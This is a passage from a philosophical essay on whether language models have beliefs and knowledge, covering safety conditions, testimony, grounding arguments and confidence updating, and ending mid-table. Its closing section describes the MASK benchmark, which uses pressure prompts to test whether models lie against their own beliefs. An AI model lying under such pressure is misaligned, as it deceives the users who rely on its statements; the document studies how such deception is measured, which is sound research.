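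Another proposal is that knowledge requires safety, meaning that the believer could not easily have been wrong. Kim applied this condition to GPT-4's users, and it gives the right result about the vandalised encyclopedia. But Canberra has been Australia's capital for about a century, so the proposition that it is the capital could not easily have been false. If safety concerned only that proposition, even a random guess of "Canberra" would be safe. The condition therefore has to cover other beliefs the model could easily have formed on a similar basis, such as that Sydney is the capital.

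An evaluator can test for safety by rewording the question, repeating it, or asking about similar countries, and seeing whether false answers appear. But she still has to judge which changes could easily have happened. A model that answers wrongly only after ten pages of deliberately misleading text may well be safe in ordinary use.

### Knowledge without an analysis

Timothy Williamson thinks that no list of conditions added to belief will define knowledge. Williamson (2022) recalls in *Where Did It Come From?* that even as a student he saw the search for such definitions as "a degenerating research programme". Each analysis met a counterexample, and the next was more complicated but seemed no closer to the truth. He argues that if people carried such definitions in their heads, they would find the word "know" almost unusable.

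Williamson still accepts that whoever knows something believes it, and that what is known is true. Something can have necessary conditions without being a combination of them. Everything red is coloured, for example, but nobody can define red by adding conditions to "coloured" without mentioning red again. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, Williamson likewise uses safety to bring out the structure of knowledge, not to reduce knowledge to something simpler.

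The failure of past definitions doesn't show that knowledge is important, so Williamson also argues that we need it to explain other things. One example is telling things apart. To discriminate between two rods by length is to come to know that their lengths differ. So the rods are indiscriminable if, for all one knows, their lengths are the same:

indiscriminable(x, y) if and only if ◊[l(x) = l(y)]

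Here l(x) is the length of x, and ◊ means "it is compatible with what is known that". If two rods have the same length, nobody can discriminate between them, though someone might wrongly think he can. The formula gives this result because only truths are known, and a truth is compatible with every other truth. It would fail if ◊ meant "compatible with what is rationally believed", since a person can rationally but falsely believe that the lengths differ. Using rational *true* belief instead would fix this, but Williamson regards such fixes as a warning sign.

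On his view, no checklist could prove to the evaluator that the model knows. She can deny that it knows if its belief is unsafe, but if it passes every test she can think of, she still has to judge the case as a whole, as people do with each other. That judgment is harder to trust with models, because people learned to recognise knowledge in other people and may have no comparable skill with a neural network.

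### Five definitions for language models

Fierro and colleagues translate five philosophical accounts into conditions on a model M. They say that M believes p if it assigns p high confidence compared with the alternatives, such as "Sydney" or "Melbourne" in place of "Canberra". M believes⁺ p, a stronger condition, if it also believes everything that follows from p and believes nothing that implies that p is false. The five definitions are:

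- **tb-knowledge (Sartwell):** p is true and M believes⁺ p.
- **j-knowledge (Nozick):** p is true, M believes p, and M or its inference to p is partly interpretable, for example because M can give a rationale.
- **g-knowledge (Williamson):** M includes p in its "knowledge bank".
- **v-knowledge (Zagzebski):** p is true, M believes p, and what causes M to believe it is "motivated only by truthfulness".
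- **p-knowledge (Austin):** M probably tb-knows p, and probably tb-knows the relevant propositions that believing p leads it to believe.

Fierro and colleagues illustrated some of these with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. It answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. They concluded that it did not tb-know that platypuses are mammals, because its other answers implied otherwise. It did j-know this, because it could explain the classification step by step, and it p-knew it, because it got most of the relevant consequences right.

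The first verdict seems harsh, because people who say that mammals don't lay eggs usually mean that mammals in general don't, and the model described platypuses as an exception in its explanation. Belief⁺ is also more than any person could achieve. Someone who believed⁺ the axioms of arithmetic would have to believe every theorem that follows from them, including those nobody has proved. No human knows arithmetic on this definition, so it is not much use for judging whether a model does.

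The other definitions also have problems. Asking a model for its rationale can't show whether, like Ingrid, it has reasons that play no part in its belief. Nozick is an odd choice of representative, since he is best known for replacing justification with the condition that the person would not believe p if p were false. If v-knowledge requires truthfulness to be the *only* motive, a chatbot would probably fail, because its raters also rewarded it for being helpful and concise. *Is Knowledge Justified True Belief?* suggests a less strict version, which keeps the traditional analysis and adds a condition about the believer manifesting intellectual powers.

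The definition of g-knowledge is the furthest from its source, Williamson, who holds that only truths are known. Fierro and colleagues say that on one extreme reading, a model g-knows whatever it outputs, and their formal appendix drops the axiom that what is known is true. A model that always answered "Sydney" could then g-know that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Fierro and colleagues advise against using g-knowledge.

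They also surveyed 105 people (their abstract rounds this to 100), about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. Respondents read a story in which a scientist establishes that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*, then rated informal versions of the definitions from 1 to 5. In the table, "agreed" means a rating of 4 or 5, and "disagreed" means 1 or 2.

| Definition | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
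|---|---|---|
| tb-knowledge | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| j-knowledge | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| g-knowledge | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| v-knowledge | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| p-knowledge | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

The low scores are hard to interpret. The tb-knowledge statement left out the requirement that a belief fit with its consequences, so philosophers may have rejected something simpler than Sartwell's view. The p-knowledge statement contained the word "useful", which Fierro and colleagues think may have misled people.

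Fierro and colleagues also asked respondents whether language models have knowledge now. Among philosophers, 11% said yes and 54% said no. Among computer scientists, 34% said yes and 31% said no, a difference of about one person. Asked whether models *can* have knowledge in theory, 24% of philosophers said yes and 33% said no, compared with 55% and 21% of computer scientists. The respondents were volunteers recruited through mailing lists and personal contacts, so the figures may not represent either profession. The figures also date from 2024, and the same people might answer differently about current models.

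### Instrumental knowledge

In *From task structures to world models*, the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul grant language models "instrumental knowledge", which they define by a certain set of abilities, and contrast it with the "worldly" knowledge that people have. They then ask how far a model with instrumental knowledge could get toward worldly knowledge. They suggest that a model that handles a task well may have learned the structure of the task, and that this structure may in turn reflect real things and how they affect each other.

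Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don’t know anything*, reject both parts of the proposal. They argue that a language model is a tool, like a map or an abacus, and that the knowledge belongs to the people who make and use it. They also deny that prediction could lead to understanding causes. Someone who sees green, yellow and red light repeating on a wall can predict the next colour without knowing that a traffic light outside produces the pattern, or what would change it.

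Being a tool doesn't seem to rule out knowledge, since a guide dog serves its owner's purposes and still knows the way home. Goddu and colleagues would presumably reply that the dog also has goals of its own, while a model only performs our tasks. Their argument therefore depends on the claim that models are not agents, which they don't defend at any length. The traffic-light example is more convincing, but it concerns causal understanding, which knowledge doesn't always require. A child who has memorised a list of capitals knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia even if she has no idea how it was chosen.

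Instrumental knowledge may not require truth, which is the main risk for an evaluator. Goddu and colleagues describe it as success at predicting the next token in particular kinds of task. If they are right, a pre-trained model that continues "As everyone knows, bats are" with "blind" could be showing instrumental knowledge of how people write, and an evaluator would be wrong to report this as knowledge that bats are blind.

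Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, proposes instead that models can acquire what Martin Davies calls tacit knowledge. Roughly, a system has tacit knowledge if a single internal state explains a range of its outputs. An evaluator could look for one state that explains all of a model's correct answers about Canberra.

### Two models that answer "Canberra"

Suppose two models both answer "Canberra" when asked "What is the capital of Australia?" An evaluator then asks each model the same question in 30 other ordinary wordings. One model answers "Canberra" every time, while the other answers "Canberra" 20 times and "Sydney" 10 times.

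| Theory | Steady model | Wavering model |
|---|---|---|
| Weak sense of "know" | Knows | Knows, if one right answer is enough |
| True belief (Sartwell) | Knows, if it has the related beliefs | Does not know, because it has no settled belief |
| Justified true belief | Knows, if the belief is also justified | Does not know, for the same reason |
| Reliabilism | Probably knows | Probably does not know, at 67% correct |
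| Safety | May know | Does not know, because a small rewording makes it wrong |
| Williamson | May know, but no test proves it | Does not know, because its belief is unsafe |
| Instrumental knowledge | Has the ability | Has the ability to a lesser degree |

Many benchmarks would score the two models the same. In a common method that goes back to Petroni and colleagues (2019), researchers turn a database entry into a sentence with a blank, and count the model as knowing the fact if it fills the blank correctly. Fierro and colleagues point out that the model has to succeed with only one wording.

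The verdicts on the wavering model could change if its errors had a pattern. Suppose all ten "Sydney" answers came after wordings that mentioned tourists. The evaluator might then say that the model knows the capital but that mentions of tourists mislead it, much as people who know the story of the ark fail to notice the wrong name in the question about Moses. The evaluator couldn't explain the errors this way if they were scattered across wordings with nothing in common.

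Steadiness alone isn't knowledge either. A third model could answer "Sydney" all 30 times. Even a model that is steadily right might be using a bad rule, such as naming whichever city its training text mentions most often near the word "capital". That rule might work for every wording of the question about Australia but fail for Turkey or Brazil. To find out, the evaluator has to ask about other countries, because more paraphrases of the same question would only confirm that the model is steady.

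### From knowledge to belief

If an evaluator does decide that a model knows that Canberra is the capital, she might think she has also shown that it has a belief:

1. Models know things, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia.
2. Whoever or whatever knows p believes p.
3. So models have beliefs.

Hofweber and colleagues' comparison to a dictionary counts against premise 1, because a model's correct answers might show only that it stores information, as a dictionary does.

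The argument also risks being circular. Most of the theories above make belief a condition for knowledge, so the evaluator would need to show that the model believes p before she could say that it knows p. Williamson's followers can avoid this if they can recognise knowledge directly, but they would then have to explain what they recognise in a model that they could not also find in a dictionary.

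Premise 2 is more widely accepted, though some philosophers reject it. In an example from Colin Radford (1966), Albert takes a quiz on English history and is convinced that he doesn't know the answers. He correctly answers that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603, though he thinks he is guessing. He also gets many other questions right. Radford concludes that Albert learned these facts and never forgot them, and so knows that Elizabeth died in 1603 without believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Blake Myers-Schulz and Eric Schwitzgebel (2013) found evidence that many ordinary speakers react to such cases the way Radford does.

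Philosophers who want to keep premise 2 can reply in two ways. David Rose and Jonathan Schaffer (2013) hold that Albert believes it, but only tacitly. Others say that he doesn't know it, perhaps because he isn't confident enough. Maria Antognazza (2020) goes further than Radford. She argues that we can't both know and believe the same thing, because we can only believe what we don't grasp directly, but few philosophers share her view.

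A model could easily resemble Albert. Suppose it replies "I don't know" to 100 questions about capitals, but gets 85 right when told to guess. On Radford's view, it may know many of these capitals without believing its answers, so premise 2 would fail for the kind of system the argument is about. On Rose and Schaffer's view, the correct answers are evidence of tacit beliefs, and the model is wrong about what it knows.

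Even if both premises are true, this argument can't establish a *false* belief. It infers "the model believes that p" from "the model knows that p", and nobody can know a falsehood, so it doesn't apply when the model answers "Sydney". At most, it could show that models can have beliefs. To show that a model falsely believes that Sydney is the capital, the evaluator would need other evidence, such as the model booking flights there for people who want to visit the parliament. That kind of evidence doesn't depend on whether the belief is true, so she could also use it for "Canberra" without first asking what the model knows.

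## Belief and knowledge without perceptual evidence

People who know that Canberra is the capital of Australia have usually seen a map or a news report, and some have seen the city itself. A model trained only on text has seen none of these. Some critics conclude that it can't know anything about Australia, however consistent its answers are. Others conclude that it can't even have beliefs about Australia, which requires a separate argument.

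The argument from evidence is about contingent facts, which are facts that could have been otherwise:

1. Knowledge of a contingent fact rests on perceptual evidence, which a system gets through its own senses or sensors.
2. A model trained only on text has no senses or sensors.
3. So it knows no contingent facts.
4. Belief doesn't require evidence, so the model may still have beliefs.

The argument from content goes further:

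1. A state is about something in the world only if the system has had perceptual contact with the world.
2. A model trained only on text has had no such contact.
3. So none of its states are about the world.
4. A belief about Australia has to be about Australia, and so does knowledge about Australia.
5. So the model has neither.

If the argument from content works, a model that answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia doesn't have a false belief about Australia, because it has no beliefs about Australia. The argument from evidence is compatible with the model having that false belief. It also doesn't rule out mathematical knowledge, because it applies only to facts that could have been otherwise, and 17 could not have failed to be prime.

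### What people know from others

Premise 1 of the argument from evidence is false of people if it means that they must perceive a fact themselves to know it. Nobody can see that Canberra is the capital. A visitor can see a large building with a flag on top, but she learns from signs, guides and books that it is the national parliament. She learned her own date of birth from others too. Philosophers call what others say or write "testimony". Gelfert (2018) writes in *Testimony* that most philosophers agree it is an important source of knowledge, and perhaps the only way to know as much as we think we do.

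A critic could reply that somebody must have perceived the fact, even if the knower didn't. But a model can meet that condition, because people who had seen Australia wrote much of its training text about Australia. The critic could also say that a hearer or reader must at least perceive the words, whereas a model receives numbers that stand for tokens. This difference doesn't seem to matter. Tyler Burge argued in 1993 that seeing or hearing the words is normally just how a message reaches us, and is not part of our justification for believing it. If he is right, a model is no worse off for receiving the message as numbers.

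### Whether a hearer needs reasons to trust a source

The more serious worry is that testimony can be false. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* notes that Plato and Locke both thought testimony an inferior source, because the hearer doesn't check the facts and has to depend on someone else's reliability and sincerity. Philosophers still disagree about what makes this dependence reasonable.

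Reductionists, who follow David Hume, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the testimony is reliable, and that these reasons can't ultimately come from testimony. She must also have no good reason to doubt it (no undefeated "defeater"). Non-reductionists, who follow Thomas Reid, hold that this second condition is enough. On their view, we have a right to believe what people tell us until we have good reason to doubt it, much as we may trust our eyes.

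The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes problem cases for each side. A three-year-old hasn't lived long enough to check whether her parents are usually right, so reductionism seems to imply that she can't learn anything from what they say. A traveller who asks a stranger for directions to her hotel seems justified in believing the answer, though she knows almost nothing about the stranger. The problem case for the other side is a person who finds a notebook that aliens have dropped. It is written in what looks like English and reports that tigers ate some of the aliens' friends. The person has no particular reason to doubt the report, but would be gullible to believe it.

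A model trained only on text has trouble meeting the reductionist's condition. Global reductionists require reasons to think that testimony in general is reliable. People already find this hard, since checking what Alice says may mean asking Bill, and checking Bill may mean asking Carly. The model can check testimony only against more testimony, except on matters it can settle by logic or arithmetic. Local reductionists require reasons to trust a particular speaker on a particular occasion. If a friend says he has a new puppy, you can go to his house and look, but the model can't.

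Agreement between sources might provide some of the missing support. Suppose ten cities could be the capital of a country and are equally likely at the start. Two sources are each right 60% of the time, their errors are spread evenly over the other nine cities, and neither copied the other. If both name Canberra, the probability that they are right is

0.6² / (0.6² + 9 × (0.4/9)²) ≈ 0.95

Two mediocre sources that agree can therefore justify a lot of confidence if their errors are independent and evenly spread among the wrong answers. Neither condition holds here, because websites copy one another and people who are wrong about Australia's capital tend to choose Sydney. The model would also need some reason to think its sources are right 60% of the time.

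Non-reductionism, on which hearers have a right to believe what they are told unless they have defeaters, is easier for a language model to satisfy. But the model's training text includes both the claim that Canberra is the capital of Australia and the claim that Sydney is. Each claim is a defeater for the other, so this right doesn't determine which to believe. Some non-reductionists also require the hearer to watch for defeaters. Pre-training doesn't obviously include anything like this, because the algorithm makes each passage more probable whether it comes from an encyclopedia or a joke. The trained model might still learn to treat encyclopedias and jokes differently, since different kinds of text follow in each.

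One hybrid view requires adults, but not young children, to have reasons for trusting a speaker. Another requires the speaker to actually be reliable, but requires of the hearer only that their trust not be irrational. This second view seems the most useful for models because it allows a model to know some claims and not others. A model could know that Canberra is the capital of Australia if it learned this mainly from people who knew it, but it could not know that bats are blind, however many people wrote that they are.

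### Whether training text tells a model anything

Testimony is a natural model for what a user writes in a prompt. If you tell a chatbot the colour of your car and then ask what colour it is, its evidence is what you told it. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that chatbots have beliefs and knowledge, but they doubt that testimony also explains what models learn in training. A model can say that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia without a user having told it. Its training text probably contained the claim, but the model didn't understand English when it received that text, and nobody can tell you something in a language you don't understand. Models also reject many claims in their training text and know things that the text never states.

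The point about understanding is weaker than it seems. Someone could memorise a page of Mongolian, learn the language later and then find out what the page says. A model also learns gradually, so it might understand a claim near the end of training that it couldn't have understood at the start.

Cappelen and Dever suggest that a model's inclination to say something may be another source of evidence for the model, and that the model may believe it because of this inclination. They compare the inclination to our sense of grammar. A native speaker can tell that a string of words is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule, and this impression is evidence because long exposure to the language produced it.

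The comparison is weaker for capitals than for grammar, because how people speak helps determine what is grammatical, while how often people write that Sydney is the capital doesn't help make it so. There is also a risk of circularity. If the inclination to say "Sydney" both produces the belief and supports it, every belief of this kind, including the false ones, comes with its own evidence. Cappelen and Dever leave open whether this would be evidence in the ordinary sense or only in an extended one.

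### Evidence as what one knows

The argument from evidence assumes that an evaluator can find out what evidence a model has before deciding what it knows. Timothy Williamson rejects this order in *Knowledge and its Limits* (2000), where he argues that a person's evidence consists of all and only the propositions she knows, a thesis he abbreviates as E = K.

One of his examples shows why a justified true belief need not be evidence. You watch a film of someone drawing balls from a bag and putting each one back. The first n balls are red, and you correctly infer that the next one is red too before you see it. Your belief is justified and true, but your evidence doesn't rule out that the next ball is black, whereas it does rule out that the first one was. If every justified true belief counted as evidence, you could add the unseen ball's color to your evidence just by predicting it.

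If E = K is right, a critic can't use a model's lack of evidence to show that it knows nothing, because she would already have to show that it knows nothing to establish that it has no evidence. This doesn't prove that the model knows something, but the critic needs a different argument, for example that the model's answers are unsafe.

E = K also implies that a false belief can't be evidence for other beliefs. A model that falsely believes Sydney is Australia's capital may infer that most embassies are there. "Sydney is the capital" can't be its evidence for this, because the model doesn't know it. At most, its evidence is that some text says Sydney is the capital. Some philosophers find this too strict, since a detective who reasons well from a false report seems to have had evidence for her conclusion. Williamson can reply that her evidence was the fact that the report made the false claim.

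### When perception misleads

Sceptical scenarios test premise 1 with the opposite kind of case, people who have plenty of perceptual experience but very little knowledge. In the best-known scenario, scientists remove a woman's brain, keep it alive in a vat and connect it to a computer that sends it the signals it would get from a normal body. She seems to see a tree and believes there is one in front of her. She doesn't know this, because there is no tree. Even if a tree happened to stand in front of the vat, her belief would be true only by luck.

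Stewart Cohen and Keith Lehrer used a similar case in 1983 to raise what philosophers now call the new evil demon problem, after the deceiving demon in Descartes. The problem concerns an ordinary woman and her twin, who have the same experiences and reason equally well, except that a demon deceives the twin about everything around her. Most people feel that if the ordinary woman is justified in believing there is a tree, so is the twin. But the process that forms the twin's beliefs almost always produces false ones, so reliabilism seems to imply that her belief isn't justified.

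Williamson denies that the two women have the same evidence. The ordinary woman knows there is a tree, so this is part of her evidence. Her twin knows only that there seems to be one, and she can't tell that she has less evidence. In later work, he says the twin's belief is excusable but not justified. The table shows how the verdicts differ.

| | Ordinary woman | Deceived twin |
|---|---|---|
| Believes there is a tree | Yes | Yes |
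| Justified, if only her own mental states matter | Yes | Yes |
| Justified, if the process must be reliable | Yes | No |
| Justified, according to Williamson | Yes | No, but she has an excuse |
| Knows there is a tree | Yes | No |

Williamson traces part of the disagreement to a tradition in epistemology that puts appearance before reality. Someone in that tradition will think the twins' shared experience matters most, and may find it strange that a model with no experience could know anything. But one twin has that experience and still lacks knowledge, because nothing connects her experience to any trees. A model trained on text may have no experience, but people who saw trees wrote some of its training text.

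The deceived-twin case also applies to language models. Two models could have the same design and training procedure, but one learns from ordinary text and the other from a copy in which someone has swapped "Canberra" and "Sydney" wherever the text would otherwise show which city is the capital. Asked for the capital of Australia, the first model answers "Canberra" and may know it. Its twin answers "Sydney" just as consistently, with equally good explanations, but has at most a false belief. If justification depends only on what is inside the system, the two are equally justified. An evaluator who examined only the models would find no difference in quality between them, and would need to know Australia's capital to tell which model could know its answer.

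### The octopus and the dictionary

The forged text case depends on the assumption that the twin's belief is about Australia. According to the argument from content, that assumption is false. A different version of the brain in a vat helps to explain why. Hilary Putnam argued in 1981 that a brain that had *always* been in a vat could not think about trees, because it would never have had any causal contact with one. If he is right, the brain could not even falsely believe that there is a tree in front of it.

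Stevan Harnad made a similar point about symbols in 1990, when he asked how anyone could learn a language from a dictionary alone, since each entry leads only to more words. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that language models are in this position, because meaning connects words to the world and can't be learned from the form of words alone.

Bender and Koller imagine a highly intelligent octopus. Two English speakers on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable, and the octopus listens in. It knows no English, but it is very good at finding patterns, and in time it can predict how one speaker will reply to the other. It has never seen the things they discuss and couldn't recognize them if it did. Then one speaker invents a catapult and writes about it. Bender and Koller think the octopus would now fail to predict the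 reply, because it can't connect what it reads to anything on the islands.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, accept that cats don't directly affect a text-only model, but point out that cats cause people to write about cats, and this text shapes the model. A state can also represent something without being its cause or its effect. For example, a barometer reading represents a coming storm because a drop in air pressure causes both.

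Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view on what the octopus can represent, but they object to the assumption that it could never work out what lies behind the messages. Scientists use visible effects to form hypotheses about things too small to see, and a capable enough reader might do the same with text. They cite work by Shai and colleagues, who trained models on sequences generated by hidden processes. The models' internal states came to reflect the structure of those processes, although the models received only the sequences.

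Colour is a good test because knowing about it seems to require sight. Patel and Pavlick tested GPT-3, an early text-only model, on colour codes, which describe a colour by the amounts of red, green and blue it contains. After seeing a few codes paired with names for reds, GPT-3 could name blues from their codes. Patel and Pavlick also rotated the colour space so that the model couldn't just recall pairs it had read. This suggests that GPT-3 had learned how colours relate to one another, but as Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge, several sets of properties could be related in the same way. The relations alone therefore don't make GPT-3's states about colours, and the states also need some connection to actual colours.

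Cappelen and Dever think the words supply this connection. They rely on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head, such as the history of its use. People can talk about Plato, who died long before they were born, because a chain of speakers connects them to him. Someone with badly mistaken beliefs about the logician Kurt Gödel can still talk about him. So it is far too much to require that speakers be able to pick out a thing when shown it, and the octopus's failure to do so proves little.

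I find this the best reply to premise 1 of the argument from content, but it leaves a gap. In Saul Kripke's original account, a speaker who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the people she learned it from, and it is unclear whether models have intentions. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe two ways to close the gap. Koch argues that a model's design takes the place of this intention, since developers build models to continue existing patterns of use. Pepp argues that repeating a name can pass on its reference without any such intention.

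Both proposals concern words, while the argument from content is about mental states. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) argues that a model's words can have meaning because they belong to an existing language, even if the model has no meaningful mental states. On his view, when a model writes "Sydney is the capital of Australia", the sentence can be about Australia and false even if the model has no false belief. Someone who defends the claim that models have beliefs therefore needs externalism about a model's internal states as well as its words.

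Cappelen and Dever also argue more directly that we already know ChatGPT can talk about Paris, because hundreds of millions of people have asked it questions and understood its answers. If talking about Paris requires some connection to the world, then ChatGPT must have that connection. They give these users' judgements far more weight than anyone's reaction to a story about an octopus. But the judgements aren't independent, since fluent text produces nearly all of them. If fluent text can make people think a system understands when it doesn't, it could mislead all of these users in the same way.

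### How confidence responds to evidence in the prompt

Another challenge to ascribing beliefs to language models concerns belief revision. Cappelen and Dever quote the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who holds that a system has beliefs about the world only if it can update them in light of evidence from the world. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that believers ought to revise a belief when they get strong evidence against it, and so must be able to. A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, which might seem to rule out such revision.

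Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do revise their answers within a conversation. In an exchange Cappelen and Dever report, a user describes a bag of 999 large red marbles and one small blue one, and takes out a marble. ChatGPT is 99.9% confident that it is red. When the user adds that the marble is small, ChatGPT's confidence that it is red drops to zero. This shows at most that active judgements can change, because the standing beliefs in the weights stay the same.

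Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested such changes more systematically. They started from Bayesian epistemology, which treats beliefs as credences that should follow the laws of probability. If H is a hypothesis, E is some evidence and θ is what the believer already knows, then

- E confirms H if P(H | E, θ) > P(H | θ);
- E disconfirms H if P(H | E, θ) < P(H | θ);
- E is irrelevant to H if the two are equal.

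They took science questions, trivia questions and school mathematics problems from existing datasets, along with a supporting passage for each. Then they changed the passages in various ways and measured how accurate and confident two OpenAI models were. In one of their three measures of confidence, the model states how likely its answer is to be right. The table gives these results for the science questions.

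| Passage in the prompt | GPT-3.5-turbo: confidence / accuracy | GPT-4o: confidence / accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% / 67.0% | 92.5% / 73.0% |
| Supporting | 94.3% / 84.1% | 98.6% / 91.5% |
| About half of the supporting passage | 92.8% / 77.0% | 94.8% / 82.0% |
| Supporting, plus sentences that contradict it | 94.5% / 84.7% | 97.7% / 90.5% |
| Conflicting with the right answer | 82.7% / 57.2% | 87.5% / 67.5% |
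| From an unrelated question | 71.4% / 53.0% | 86.1% / 70.0% |
| Right answer reached by luck | 83.5% / 85.4% | 90.2% / 88.0% |

Good evidence made both models more confident and more accurate, as it should. Irrelevant passages lowered their confidence and accuracy, although they should have had no effect. Passages from an entirely different field, such as mathematics for a science question, lowered them less than passages from the same field. The models also often used a passage's answer when it was based on a guess or a vague memory, which is poor evidence.

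In a second task, every passage contained the right answer, but some passages seemed more trustworthy than others. The models stated higher confidence when the passage cited a reputable source than when it came from an anonymous post, yet they were more accurate with the anonymous posts. So the models responded to signs of reliability but didn't use them well.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the models don't have justified beliefs in the Bayesian sense, though they add that this doesn't settle whether models have beliefs or knowledge. The results for conflicting passages are especially hard to interpret because the models reported confidence in whatever answer they gave, and that answer could change. On the mathematics problems, conflicting passages raised GPT-3.5-turbo's average confidence from 74% to 93% while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. The model may have failed to lower its confidence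 in an answer when given evidence against it, or the passage may have led the model to a new, false answer and reduced its confidence in the old one, as a Bayesian would recommend. To tell which happened, researchers would have to measure the model's confidence in one fixed answer before and after it reads the passage.

The results weren't compared with human performance, and people also get distracted by irrelevant text. Both models are several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. But the supporting passages clearly helped, which counts against the claim that text can't serve as evidence for a model at all.

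### What images, search and tools change

Many current systems receive more than text. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that models such as GPT-4o process words and images in a shared space, so a picture of a cat and the word "cat" can produce related internal states. For such a system, premise 2 of the argument from content is false if processing a photograph counts as perceptual contact. A photograph has a direct causal connection to its subject, which is at least one feature that critics ask for. For example, a photo of one identical twin is not a photo of her sister, however alike they look.

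Millière and Buckner report an argument by Coelho Mollo and Millière that a model's states are about the world only if training selected them for being right about the world. On this view, images are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to have such states. Fine-tuning on human ratings can select for them in a text-only model when raters reward accuracy, while training on images might fail to, for example if it rewarded only plausible captions.

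Search gives a model more testimony. The model can find newer claims and compare sources, which helps if the sources are independent. Cappelen and Dever say that further testimony can relieve a suspicion about testimony, and that nobody can step outside all of their evidence to check it. That is true, but a check is better when it usually goes wrong for different reasons than the thing it checks, as touch does with sight. Ten websites that copied one article are a poor check on each other because they will all repeat its errors.

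Tools let a system check what it has been told without relying on more testimony. Suppose a manual says that a function sorts a list from smallest to largest. A system that can run programs can try the function and find that it sorts from largest to smallest. If it does this often enough, it can build a record of which manuals are right, which is the kind of independent reason that reductionists require. Sensors allow checks outside software too. Google's PaLM-E, which Goldstein and Levinstein describe, connected a language model to a robot that could find a bag of potato chips on a counter and pick it up. A system that reads its own camera or thermometer has perceptual evidence, so the argument from evidence doesn't apply to what it learns that way.

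But adding a camera doesn't change where the model's other answers came from. For example, a robot that has seen many kitchens still learned the capital of Australia from text.

### Three verdicts

These arguments leave three possible verdicts on a text-only model.

| Verdict | What its defenders must accept | If the model answers "Canberra" | If it answers "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ascriptions can apply | Text can give a model beliefs about the world and knowledge of it | It may know this | It may falsely believe this |
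| Only belief can apply | Knowledge needs perception, or independent reasons to trust a source | It may truly believe this | It may falsely believe this |
| Neither can apply | The model has no states about the world | It has written a true sentence | It has written a false sentence |

Lack of perception alone gives little support to the third verdict, because people can think about many things they have never perceived. Someone born blind can believe that ripe tomatoes are red. A defender of this verdict would do better to argue that models lack beliefs for some other reason, such as what their training rewards. On Grindrod's view, an evaluator could still call the model's sentences false.

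The second verdict is more plausible, but it is hard to apply to models without also applying it to people. If knowledge requires independent reasons to trust a source, young children know very little of what their parents tell them, and adults know much less history than they think. An evaluator who accepted this verdict could also deny that a model knows any contingent fact about Australia, such as which city is its capital, without checking whether the model's answer is true.

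The first verdict seems to me the best supported, if models have beliefs at all. It keeps the usual difference between ascribing belief and ascribing knowledge. It also requires the most work from an evaluator, who has to consider where each answer came from. The same model might know that Canberra is the capital of Australia, because it learned this mostly from text by people who knew it, and falsely believe that bats are blind, because many people have written that they are.

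## Telling a false belief from a lie, a guess and a role

A model can write that bats are blind without believing it. It might be lying, guessing or playing a character, or it might have misunderstood what the question was about. One answer isn't enough to tell these cases apart, so an evaluator has to look at what else the model says and does.

### Five explanations of one answer

Suppose a user writes, "My sister is moving to New South Wales, in Australia. What's the capital?" and a model replies "Sydney". The user wanted the capital of Australia, which the evaluator knows is Canberra.

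| Explanation | What it means here | What the evaluator should find if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | The model believes that Sydney is Australia's capital | The same mistake in other wordings, in what follows from it, and in other settings |
| Lie | The model believes that the capital is Canberra, and says "Sydney" so that the user will believe it | "Canberra" when the model has no reason to mislead, and actions that fit Canberra |
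| Guess or confabulation | The model has no settled belief and produces a plausible city | Different cities on different occasions |
| Role | The model speaks for a character who would say "Sydney" | "Canberra" when the role ends |
| Misreading | The model answers about New South Wales, whose capital really is Sydney | "Canberra" when the question names the country |

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from what one believes, intending someone to accept it as true. So an evaluator who says that a model lied is ascribing a belief to it, and a philosopher who thinks models have no beliefs can't accuse them of lying. Under this definition, a true statement can also be a lie. For example, a model would be lying if it believed Sydney was Australia's capital but said "Canberra" to mislead someone.

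Psychologists use the word "confabulation" for making up an answer without noticing, as some patients with memory damage do. A confabulated answer can be detailed and confident, so a fluent explanation doesn't rule out confabulation. AI researchers more often say "hallucination", but many use the word for any false output that isn't deliberate, which groups guesses with false beliefs.

The explanations can also combine. A press officer speaking in a role may still lie. A model might guess at first and then treat its guess as settled for the rest of the conversation.

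### How MASK separates lying from error

MASK stands for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge. It contains 1,500 examples, of which Ren and colleagues published 1,000 and held back 500 to check whether developers had tuned their models to the public ones. Each example concerns a proposition whose truth the researchers have established, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test then has four steps:

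1. The researchers ask the model about the proposition in a neutral setting, where its only instruction is to be a helpful assistant. They ask the direct question three times. For yes-or-no propositions, they also ask two related questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief.
2. Separately, they give the model a "pressure prompt", which describes a situation where a false statement would be useful, such as writing a press statement for a company with something to hide.
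3. A grading model reads each response and extracts the position it takes on the proposition, if it takes one.
4. A program compares the statement with the belief to measure honesty, and the belief with the truth to measure accuracy.

In the case of Australia's capital, these comparisons would give four possible results.

| Answer in the neutral setting | Answer under pressure | Honest? | Accurate? |
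|---|---|---|---|
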